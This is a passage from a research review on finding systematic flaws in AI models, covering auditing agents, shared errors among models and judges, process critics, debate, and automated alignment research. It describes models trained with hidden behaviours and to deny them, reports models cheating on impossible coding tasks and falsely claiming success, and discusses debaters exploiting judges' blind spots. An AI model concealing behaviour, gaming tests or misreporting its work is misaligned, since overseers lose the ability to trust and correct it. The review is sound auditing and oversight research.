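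Counting only errors can also create a false pattern. For example, 8 of 20 errors might involve dates only because 40% of all the questions do. *Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models* avoids this problem by grouping every sentence of the reasoning, including sentences from correct solutions, so each group has a success rate. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini were almost perfect at calculating in sequence but much worse at counting combinations under restrictions. GPT-4o-mini also did the analysis, so it was partly assessing its own work.

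Some researchers instead use a fixed list of failures. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) had a language model label 16 kinds of reasoning failure in attempts to diagnose faults in cloud software. A fixed list makes it easier to compare models and to check which failures predict a wrong diagnosis, but it can't reveal a kind of failure that isn't on it.

For images, the corresponding method is slice discovery, which looks for slices (sets of inputs that share some property) on which a classifier does unusually badly. For example, a classifier for collapsed lungs may rely on the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment, and so miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) used a network trained on pictures and captions to turn each image into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for images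 with similar content. They then looked for groups of images with similar content and similar errors, and searched for a phrase to describe each group by comparing the phrase's numbers with the group's.

In a test on 1,235 known slices, the method found 36%, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and named the slice exactly in 35% of cases. Because it missed most of the known slices, a search that finds no flaws is weak evidence that a model has none.

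### Grouping the explanations

Grouping errors can't expose a flaw that hasn't caused any errors yet. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis, which groups the reasons for a classifier's answers, including the correct ones. For each image, the researchers computed a heatmap of how much each pixel contributed to the answer. They shrank the heatmaps to a common size and clustered them by similarity. A person then had to look at only a few examples from each group.

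In some groups of photographs that one classifier had labelled "horse", the heatmaps centred on the animal and its rider. In others, the important pixels were in a corner, over a line of text naming the photographs' source. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the collection carried this text. When the researchers removed it, the classifier no longer recognized the horse, and when they pasted it onto a photograph of a car, the classifier labelled the photograph "horse". Ordinary testing had missed the flaw because the test photographs came from the same collection and carried the same text.

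The tag was an easy case because it always appeared in much the same place. A cue that moves around, or one that covers the whole picture, like a colour tint, would probably not produce such a neat group. Researchers could try the same approach on language models by grouping attribution graphs, but generating thousands of them would take a lot of computation.

### Searching for inputs that fail

An investigator can also train a program to make the system fail. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. They kept KataGo fixed during the training. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it played so badly in general that human amateurs could beat it.

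In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The opponent set up a small, safe group and let KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The opponent then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo didn't respond until it was too late to save the ring, and it lost so many stones that it lost the game. KataGo had learned by playing millions of games against itself, but neither side would normally play this way, so the weakness was unlikely to come up.

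People could learn the strategy from the recorded games. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. This is good evidence that the flaw is systematic, since a person who understood the strategy could reliably produce the failure in new games. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs.

Repairing the flaw proved difficult. KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training, which helped against the original attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that repair, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. New opponents trained against the repaired programs still won roughly 80% to 90% of their games. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring. The retrained programs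 had apparently learned to recognize particular versions of the trap without learning to judge rings correctly in general. Testing a repair only on the failures that prompted it would not have revealed this.

### Agents that look for planted flaws

Go has a clear definition of failure, and a program can play thousands of games to search for failures. Most of what a language model does has no such definition, so researchers have started using other language models as auditors. They test an auditor by planting a flaw in a model and checking whether the auditor finds it.

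For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours included agreeing with users who were wrong and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Half of the versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The team then trained all of them not to admit their behaviour when asked.

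The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned each version until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged that any of the ten was right, which is a lenient standard. The team ran the auditor 16 times on each version with each set of tools:

| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
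|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that had the model continue pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper that had the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that supplied the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Answers with the activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper was another language model that wrote many varied prompts for the auditor. Without it, the same three techniques were no better than ordinary chat, partly because the auditor seldom used them well. Pushing the activations towards honesty did harm because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor followed these false leads.

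Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly on the easiest versions, those trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on versions trained on conversations with the same weaker training, and they lowered the rate by 3 to 4 points on versions with the stronger training. In one case, the features active in a model pointed to AI regulation, and the auditor found the model's bias against such regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. However, the helper that supplied first words found it in 15 without access to the activations.

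Success also depends on how researchers plant the flaw. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. They adjusted the training so that different versions showed a given quirk about equally often. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the quirk in 41% of cases when researchers had trained the quirk in directly, but in only 16% when the model had learned it from another model's answers. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also found a correlation between measures of how realistic a planted behaviour is and how easily an audit detects it, though it didn't show that realism was the cause.

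A planted flaw may also be too weak to find. Before using 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning (2026)* checked whether they showed their stated behaviour. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed. If an auditor reports nothing on one of the other six, the reason may be that the flaw was not planted successfully, rather than that the auditor missed it.

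### Flaws that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues found the error with randomNum by searching ordinary conversations. They ran a model 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had a stronger model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flag unexpected behaviour. The stronger model then proposed causes and tested them with 5 to 15 prompt edits, rerunning the original model each time. A separate judge assessed how well the results supported the explanation. Each investigation costs about one or two dollars, and the team ran thousands.

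The measured effects of the edits are more reliable than the explanations. Karvonen and colleagues expect many explanations to be partly wrong or to miss an important cause, so they used only the measured effects to test interpretability tools. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. Claude did no better when it was also given any of three tools that describe activations, including activation oracles.

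They suggest that planted flaws are unusually easy to see in activations. A model trained to hide a secret word may represent that word even when nothing in the conversation relates to it. The cause of a natural error is usually already in the prompt, as the names max and min were. The tools often described both the cause and the behaviour, but for one tool, only 0.6% of the edits that mattered had an output stating that the cause led to the behaviour.

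The review *Understanding AI from the Inside (2026)* also concludes that such tools give auditing agents no clear gains, but it relies on work led by Karvonen, so it adds little independent support. The experiment also allowed the tools only to read activations, so it isn't evidence against swapping or suppressing activations.

### Checking what the search reports

An auditor that finds real flaws may also report many that don't matter or don't exist. Liu and Yang (2026) measured both in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*. They trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, then made three flawed copies of each, for example by reversing the effect of a known risk factor. They had GPT-6 Astra audit all 32 without telling it which were flawed. Astra could see only the models' predictions for patients it made up. It found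 the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs.

Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real that was too small or was true only of some patients, but 15% of all checkable reports described nothing that Liu and Yang could find in the model. Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of the unaltered models. On the flawed models, it almost always put the planted flaw first, so the order of the list was useful. But the instructions had named the three kinds of flaw to look for, and a simple script written for those kinds found all 24. The experiment doesn't show how well Astra would find a kind of flaw that nobody had described.

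To confirm a suspected flaw, an investigator needs to test the model on fresh inputs, some with the supposed trigger and some without it, as when testing for a pupil's bug. Suppose the model fails on 40 of 50 inputs with the trigger and 3 of 50 without it. The failure rates are 80% and 6%, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 61 to 87 percentage points, a larger gap than one-off slips would produce.

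The new inputs should also test how far the flaw extends. Karvonen and colleagues tried other names for the parameters of randomNum and found that "upper" and "lower" also caused the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. The words "max" and "min" alone are therefore unlikely to have been responsible. A function called "average" that returns a sum would test whether misleading names in general cause errors or only names that suggest a range.

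### When the trigger is rare

A flaw with a rare trigger looks like a slip in ordinary testing. Suppose a model slips on 1% of all questions and always fails on one kind of question, which makes up 1 in 2,000. A test of 4,000 questions will produce about 40 slips and two systematic errors, and those two errors may seem unrelated. There is also a 14% chance that the test contains no question of that kind. A model with the flaw would score almost the same as one without it.

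Resampling the failed questions can help separate the two systematic errors from most of the slips. The investigator can then look for a trigger the two questions share and write 50 more questions that contain it. If the model fails on nearly all of them, an error that was barely visible in the original test becomes obvious.

Choosing inputs can work much better than sampling them. One of Liu and Yang's planted flaws reversed the effect of being unconscious, which changed the predictions for only 1% of patients. Astra found it in all three runs because it could make up any number of unconscious patients. The flaw it missed affected 18% of patients but changed their predictions much less. An auditor can try every input when there are only 25, but nobody can list every possible trigger in a conversation.

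One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditor rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, and none of the tools that used activations helped. When a helper had the model write the users' messages, the invented users began to say that they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger. The auditor then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. This probably worked because the model had learned the trigger from narrow training on this one behaviour. A flaw that arose by accident in ordinary training might not show up in the messages the model writes.

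## Which errors get past votes, critics and judges

Most people rely on routine checks when they use a model, such as taking the most common answer from several runs or asking a second model or a person to review the result. Few search the model for hidden flaws first. Routine checks remove many one-off execution errors, but an error tends to survive when the other runs repeat it or the reviewer would have made it too.

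### What a majority can fix

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions. On 80 of them, each run has a 70% chance of being right. On the other 20, the model follows a flawed procedure, and each run has a 10% chance of being right. A single run gets 56 + 2 = 58 questions right on average.

Now suppose we run the model 11 times on every question and take the majority answer. If the runs are independent and each is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

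$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k}\, p^{k} (1-p)^{11-k}$$

This is 92% when $p$ is 0.7 and 0.03% when $p$ is 0.1, so the vote gets about 74 questions right. Other numbers of runs give these averages:

| Runs per question | Right on the 80 | Right on the 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.0 | 2.0 | 58.0 |
| 3 | 62.7 | 0.6 | 63.3 |
| 11 | 73.7 | 0.0 | 73.7 |
| 31 | 79.2 | 0.0 | 79.2 |

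More runs bring the total closer to 80 but never past it. When a model is right in fewer than half its runs, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. Voting removes variance but not bias, as averaging did for o4-mini.

The size of the majority can mislead too. In this example, about 23 of the 100 questions get at least ten matching votes out of eleven, and about 14 of those 23 answers are wrong, because the model is more consistent when it follows the flawed procedure than when it handles a question properly. If it were right in 95% of runs on the 80 questions it handles properly, only about 16% of the near-unanimous answers would be wrong. So a large majority is good evidence that an answer is right only if the model is very reliable on those questions.

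With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If a model writes the right number in 40% of runs and its wrong numbers are scattered, the right number wins easily. If half of all runs give the same wrong number, that number wins. Votes are therefore more likely to miss errors from a stable flawed procedure, which keeps producing the same answer, than slips, which usually scatter.

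Voting can also correct some systematic errors. A model that drops 30% of its carries has a systematic flaw, but its wrong answers to a long addition rarely match. With three carries, only 34% of runs are right, yet no single wrong answer appears in more than about 15% of runs. A vote over enough runs would fix nearly all of these errors.

### Polling different models

A majority vote among different models can correct the errors caused by one model's flawed procedure, provided that the models fail on different questions. Suppose three models are each consistently wrong on 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions. If the three sets of 20 are unrelated, the majority is right on about 90 questions. If all three models fail on the same 20, the majority is right on 80, no better than one model alone. If all three fail on the same 10 and their other failures are unrelated, the majority is right on about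 87.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared a majority vote of 15 models with the best single model. The best model answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, while the vote got 84.3% right. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Part of this shortfall comes from giving weak models the same vote as strong ones, but voting would have made up for that if the models' errors had been independent. On yes-or-no questions, a majority vote of 15 models with independent errors, each right 70% of the time, would be right 95% of the time.

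At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper's conclusion that the models collectively know the answers seems too generous, because at least one of 15 independent random guessers would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions. The models in the study weren't guessing at random, but a lone right answer among 15 may still be luck, and nobody could tell which model to believe without the answer key.

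### Measuring shared errors

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. To find out whether they share errors, we need to compare their agreement with what their accuracy predicts. Error consistency, a measure that Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 for image classifiers, does this. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. If the models have accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ and are independent, that share should be

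$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

Error consistency is the excess agreement divided by the largest excess possible:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 questions right. If their errors were independent, both would be right on about 64 questions and both wrong on about 4, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If they are instead both wrong on 12 questions, they are both right on 72, and $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.84. Then $k$ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5.

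This calculation ignores which wrong answers the models gave, though that decides whether they outvote a third model or split the vote. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, changed the formula to take it into account. Their measure, CAPA, replaces $c_{\text{obs}}$ with the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities:

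$$c^{p}_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{questions}}\ \sum_{\text{options } o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

The expected agreement in CAPA is based on the assumption that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. With four options, the two models in the example have an expected agreement of 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. Error consistency is 0.5 whichever wrong options they choose on the 12 questions, but CAPA is 0.54 if they always choose the same one and 0.19 if they always choose different ones.

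In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used a simpler measure on many more models. They measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models chose at random among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

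Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even after allowing for these similarities. Goel and colleagues also report that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable. Choosing two strong models from rival companies therefore doesn't guarantee an independent check. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

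The comparison with random choice exaggerates how much models have in common, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If 70% of errors on a question go to one option, 20% to another and 10% to the last, two independent models that both answer wrongly will choose the same option 54% of the time. The correlation may therefore come partly from the questions rather than the models' training. The cause makes little difference to a vote, because the tempting option wins either way.

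Mistakes in the answer key are a more serious concern, because they can make a right answer shared by all the good models look like a shared error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of about 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, the most popular one would have attracted about 23% of them. The actual share varied widely, from 23% up to 100% on some questions. These questions are the most likely to reveal common misconceptions, but also the most likely to have faulty keys, so an investigator should check the key before looking for a flaw in the models.

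### When one model marks another

A model judging without an answer key has to rely on the answer it would have given. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and a weaker model is right on 60 of those 80. Both are wrong on the other 20, and on 12 of these they give the same wrong answer. The judge marks those 12 as correct, so it credits the weaker model with 72 correct answers instead of 60. A perfect model would score only 80, because the judge would mark it wrong on the 20 questions that the judge gets wrong.

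Kim, Garg and colleagues used leading models' answers in place of the answer key and found that these judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-form answers from 39 models without an answer key. They measured how similar each judge was to each model on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because more accurate models deserve higher marks and also resemble a good judge more closely. With the models' accuracy held constant, the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although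 the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice versions and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves. The data may not be evidence of such a preference, since a judge whose own answer is B will approve every model that answers B, whether or not it favors similar models. In either case, anyone who uses a model as a judge should check a sample of its marks against known answers, separately for each model it marks.

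### Critics that check each step

Judging only the final answer ignores most of the available evidence when a model writes out its reasoning. A process reward model scores every step. Its training data are solutions in which people have marked each step as correct or incorrect, and it learns to estimate the probability $q_i$ that step $i$ is correct, given the problem and the earlier steps. One way to score a whole solution is to multiply the estimates:

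$$\text{score} = \prod_i q_i$$

A solution with steps rated 0.98, 0.97 and 0.20 scores 0.19, while one with steps rated 0.95, 0.96 and 0.94 scores 0.86. A user can generate many solutions and keep the one with the highest score.

The main early result, summarized in *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), came from Lightman and colleagues in 2023. They trained a model to judge individual steps in mathematical solutions and released 800,000 human judgments of such steps. Training on steps let their system solve 78% of a set of competition problems, substantially more than training on final answers alone. Mathematics suits the method because its steps are explicit and its errors are fairly unambiguous. *FindTheFlaws* leaves open whether the method would work as well in medicine or law.

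A critic is a model that describes the flaws it finds instead of giving a number. In a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, people who saw a model's critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws than people working unaided. But the tasks were fairly easy, so *FindTheFlaws* introduced five harder collections, covering medicine; science and mathematics; law and surgery; programming; and Lojban, an artificial language with a strict grammar. Experts marked where the solutions go wrong.

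The team gave these solutions to five models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model had to decide whether a solution was flawed and, if so, name the flaw. The leading models performed similarly on the decision but differed more on naming the flaw, where GPT-4o did much worse. A critic can often make the right decision by solving the problem itself and comparing answers, without finding the faulty step.

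That shortcut fails when flawed reasoning reaches a correct conclusion. Part of the programming collection contained explanations that gave the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. Models named the flaws in these much less often than in explanations with a wrong verdict. The programmers' descriptions also matched the recorded flaw less often, in 26% of explanations with a right verdict compared with 60% of those with a wrong one. Some of this gap probably reflects disagreement about which flaw in a poor explanation matters most. Even so, the gap suggests that critics would often overlook a flawed procedure on the inputs where it happens to work.

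Critics also need different knowledge to catch different errors. If a solution to 52 − 38 contains the step "12 − 8 = 5", almost any critic can catch the error by redoing one small calculation. A solution that reads "8 − 2 = 6, 5 − 3 = 2, so the answer is 26" is harder to check because both equations are true. Its error is the unstated premise that one may subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column. A critic that knows how to subtract will object to this, but one with the same bug will approve every step.

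Training on labelled steps doesn't remove this weakness, because a process reward model, like a probe, learns any mistake its labellers share. Picking the best of many solutions then makes the problem worse, because the system will select a solution that confidently repeats that mistake over one that avoids it.

*FindTheFlaws* doesn't test shared premises directly, and researchers or models deliberately inserted many of its flaws. On the science and mathematics collections, the team also gave a model the correct solution alongside the flawed one and asked it to describe the first error. Its description matched the recorded error in 74% and 93% of cases, and the team concludes that critics without the correct solution miss errors they can recognize. This suggests that an outside source of correct answers can help a critic more than another reading of the same text.

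### Debate and the judge's blind spots

Models may eventually produce work that people can't check step by step. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for a human judge to evaluate such work. Two models argue over a claim, and each tries to expose the other's errors. They keep breaking the disagreement into smaller questions until they reach one the judge can answer. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to refute, so the honest side has the advantage.

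The method depends on the judge's answers to those small questions. If the judge makes only random errors, asking again or asking several people will correct most of them. But people also make systematic errors, which may lead every judge to the same wrong answer. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a way to deal with some of these errors.

Irving treats the judge as a function $H$ that takes a question and returns an answer, possibly with some randomness. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions drawn from some distribution $\mu$, and that nobody knows which ones:

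$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\big[H(x)\ \text{is wrong}\big] \le \varepsilon$$

A low error rate can still be dangerous here, because the debaters choose the questions. If a judge is wrong on one question in 1,000 and a dishonest debater can rest its case on any of 10,000 small questions, the judge will get about ten of them wrong, and the debater needs only one. The debater doesn't need to know the judge's weaknesses in advance, because training rewards any argument that wins, including those that rest on a question the judge gets wrong.

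Irving's remedy gives the opposing debater a limited veto. Alice argues for a claim, and Bob argues against it. Bob may choose a set of questions and change the judge's answers to them however he likes, as long as the set makes up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$. If Alice's case depends on one answer that the judge would get wrong, Bob can overrule it. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such set of changes. A true claim with many separate lines of support would pass, but a correct case that rests on a single question would fail.

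Bob's set could be far too large to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. When the judge answers a question, the system asks Cliff whether to allow a change, resetting him each time so that his decisions stay consistent. It also tests him on a random sample of questions to confirm that he doesn't intervene too often. Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, which Irving admits could be very hard. The method's guarantees are also unclear when the debaters' computing power is limited. The proposal is still theoretical and has not been tested in experiments.

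The choice of $\mu$ is a further problem. People might be wrong on only 0.1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters may ask very strange questions, most of which could fall within that 0.1%. Researchers can observe which questions the debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

In a comment on Irving's post, the cryptographer Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ when, for many of the important questions, nobody has correct answers to compare with the judge's. He also doubted that many true claims would survive Bob's veto. His analogy was a judge who can always tell whether a program will eventually stop, which no general method can do. If Alice claims that a certain program stops, Bob can overrule every answer from the judge that bears on it, because those answers are a tiny fraction of the judge's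 answers about all programs. Alice then loses unless she can prove the claim on her own.

Irving replied only to the question about $\varepsilon$. Where people become more accurate with more time and expertise, researchers could compare ordinary judgments with ones made under those better conditions, though they would still need to know $\mu$. Alternatively, they could raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. Irving said the second option "isn't amazing", and it does seem weak as a safety measure, because the largest veto that still allows useful work may not cover all the judge's errors. Irving did not address the analogy, which suggests that the veto works best on claims with broad support, while many hard questions depend on a few specialized judgments.

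Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that people make more errors when tired, rushed or manipulated, and that manipulation pushes the errors in a direction the manipulator chooses. A debater could therefore create blind spots as well as find them, and a value of $\varepsilon$ measured under calm conditions would be too low.

### People who trust the model they are checking

Debate has to improve on the ways people already check a model's answers. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who chatted with a language model answered hard questions better than the model alone or people without it. This seemed to show that ordinary conversation was enough to catch some of the model's errors.

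Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalyzed the transcripts and suggested a simpler explanation. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and guesses among four options on the others, scoring about 48% alone. The model is right on 70% of questions, including 70% of those the person doesn't know. Together they score 30% + 0.7 × 70% = 79%, even though the person detects no errors on unfamiliar questions. If the model improves until it knows everything the person knows, the pair no longer outscores the model alone.

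The transcripts fit this account on general-knowledge questions. Participants who ended with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, those who ended with a wrong one had sent 5.6, and those who sent none did best. But people probably also send more messages about harder questions, so the pattern doesn't prove that conversation failed to help. The pattern didn't appear in a second task, about long stories that participants had no time to read. Recchia and colleagues didn't expect the strategy to work there, because few participants could have known the answers.

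They then ran their own experiment with 106 freelance workers, who each answered 48 two-option questions about law, surgery and Lojban. Participants knew that GPT-4's answers were usually but not always correct. They saw its answer to a question, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without other AI systems. Half of them also received research suggestions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

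The suggestions didn't help. Participants who had them were right on 73% of questions and those without them on 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone was right on 75%, so participants would have done about as well by accepting every answer. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer. The same model produced both the mistakes and the suggestions, so this critic, too, may share the premise behind the error.

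After their research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers even when the answers were wrong, though their confidence rose more when the answers were right. Several said they had found nothing that contradicted the model. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs.

A person who searches carefully and finds no contradiction could reasonably become somewhat more confident. But if participants had begun with an accurate idea of GPT-4's reliability and weighed the evidence correctly, their average confidence in its *wrong* answers should not have risen. They may have initially trusted GPT-4 less than its record justified, which would explain part of the rise. The participants were also not experts, and the experiment didn't test a full debate. Recchia and colleagues caution that their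 results reveal little about stronger methods. They do suggest that such methods should have to outperform simply accepting the model's answer on questions where the judge has already seen that answer.

### The case against automated alignment research

Missed errors matter more when the work under review is research on whether the next AI system is safe. Irving and three colleagues at the AI Security Institute considered this case in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A leading proposal is to let AI agents do more and more of this research, with each generation helping to assess the next.

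Bowkis and colleagues set aside deliberate sabotage by the agents. Each round of research has to end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next system is to covertly pursue a hidden goal. Researchers can't measure that directly, because letting a dangerous system act freely would be too risky, so they have to infer it from substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. They must then judge how far results on weaker models apply to stronger ones, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgment on such questions is systematically flawed.

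Agents trained on human approval will therefore learn some of the same flaws, and human reviewers will miss the resulting errors. Bowkis and colleagues expect these errors to be harder to find than those in human research. Training for approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. If reviewers catch 90 of 100 obvious errors and 10 of 100 subtle ones, 90% of the errors that get through are subtle. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as a file name that reveals to the tested model that it is being tested. They may eventually use arguments that people can't follow, and they can produce far more papers than anyone can read closely.

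Errors can arise even if every paper is sound. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that the next system has a hidden goal, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and there is still a 20% chance the theory is false, in which case the papers provide no evidence. The chance of a hidden goal is then about 10%, a hundred times higher. Agents with the same weights and training data are especially likely to share such assumptions.

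Scientists in other fields have also shared errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance thought to carry light, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety researchers can't count on correcting their errors the same way, because the experiment that reveals the error might be the release of a dangerous system.

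They see two ways to train agents to make these judgments well, and neither is ready. Researchers could train agents on similar tasks with known answers and hope that the skill carries over, but they could not directly check that it had. They could instead use a method such as debate to divide a judgment into easier parts. Some parts would still be hard to judge, and current methods have no good way to recombine uncertain answers whose errors are correlated.

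The argument is plausible, but the paper contains no experiments, and its evidence about current models is indirect. It notes that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of a set of impossible programming tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29% of samples. Because people detected these errors, these cases show that agents can produce misleading work, but not how much of it gets past review.

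In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Carlsmith had been more hopeful about part of the work, arguing that much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. The two positions are closer than they seem, since Bowkis and colleagues worry less about whether an experiment was done properly than about what it implies for a much more capable system.

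A commenter on *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a LessWrong summary of the paper, argued that the paper overstates the danger of false confidence. The commenter expected people to know that AI-generated research contains errors and to discount it, so millions of papers might persuade them only as much as thousands of human ones, and the main problem would be slow progress. Discounting would help, but the right discount depends on how much the papers share. In the example with ten papers, treating each one as lowering the odds of a hidden goal by a factor of only 1.2 gives a 14% chance of such a goal, close to the correct 10%. With 100 such papers, the same discount gives a chance of about one in 80 million, even though the shared theory still leaves a 10% chance.

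Other commenters thought the problem was wider than the paper suggests. One pointed to the models banks used to price mortgage securities before 2008. The mathematics was sound, but the estimates came from a period when house prices had only risen, and combining the results more carefully would not have exposed that. A commenter who tests physical AI systems, however, thought engineers could make part of the problem measurable by listing the situations that matter and checking whether the tests cover them. He accepted that this would not help with correlated evidence.

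A more modest suggestion was to record the assumptions and datasets behind each piece of research, so that a reviewer can see when one fault would undermine three results. This can reveal only the dependencies somebody thought to record. To find out what reviewers miss, Bowkis and colleagues propose hiding errors in a collection of research papers and having a second team search for them with agents' help.
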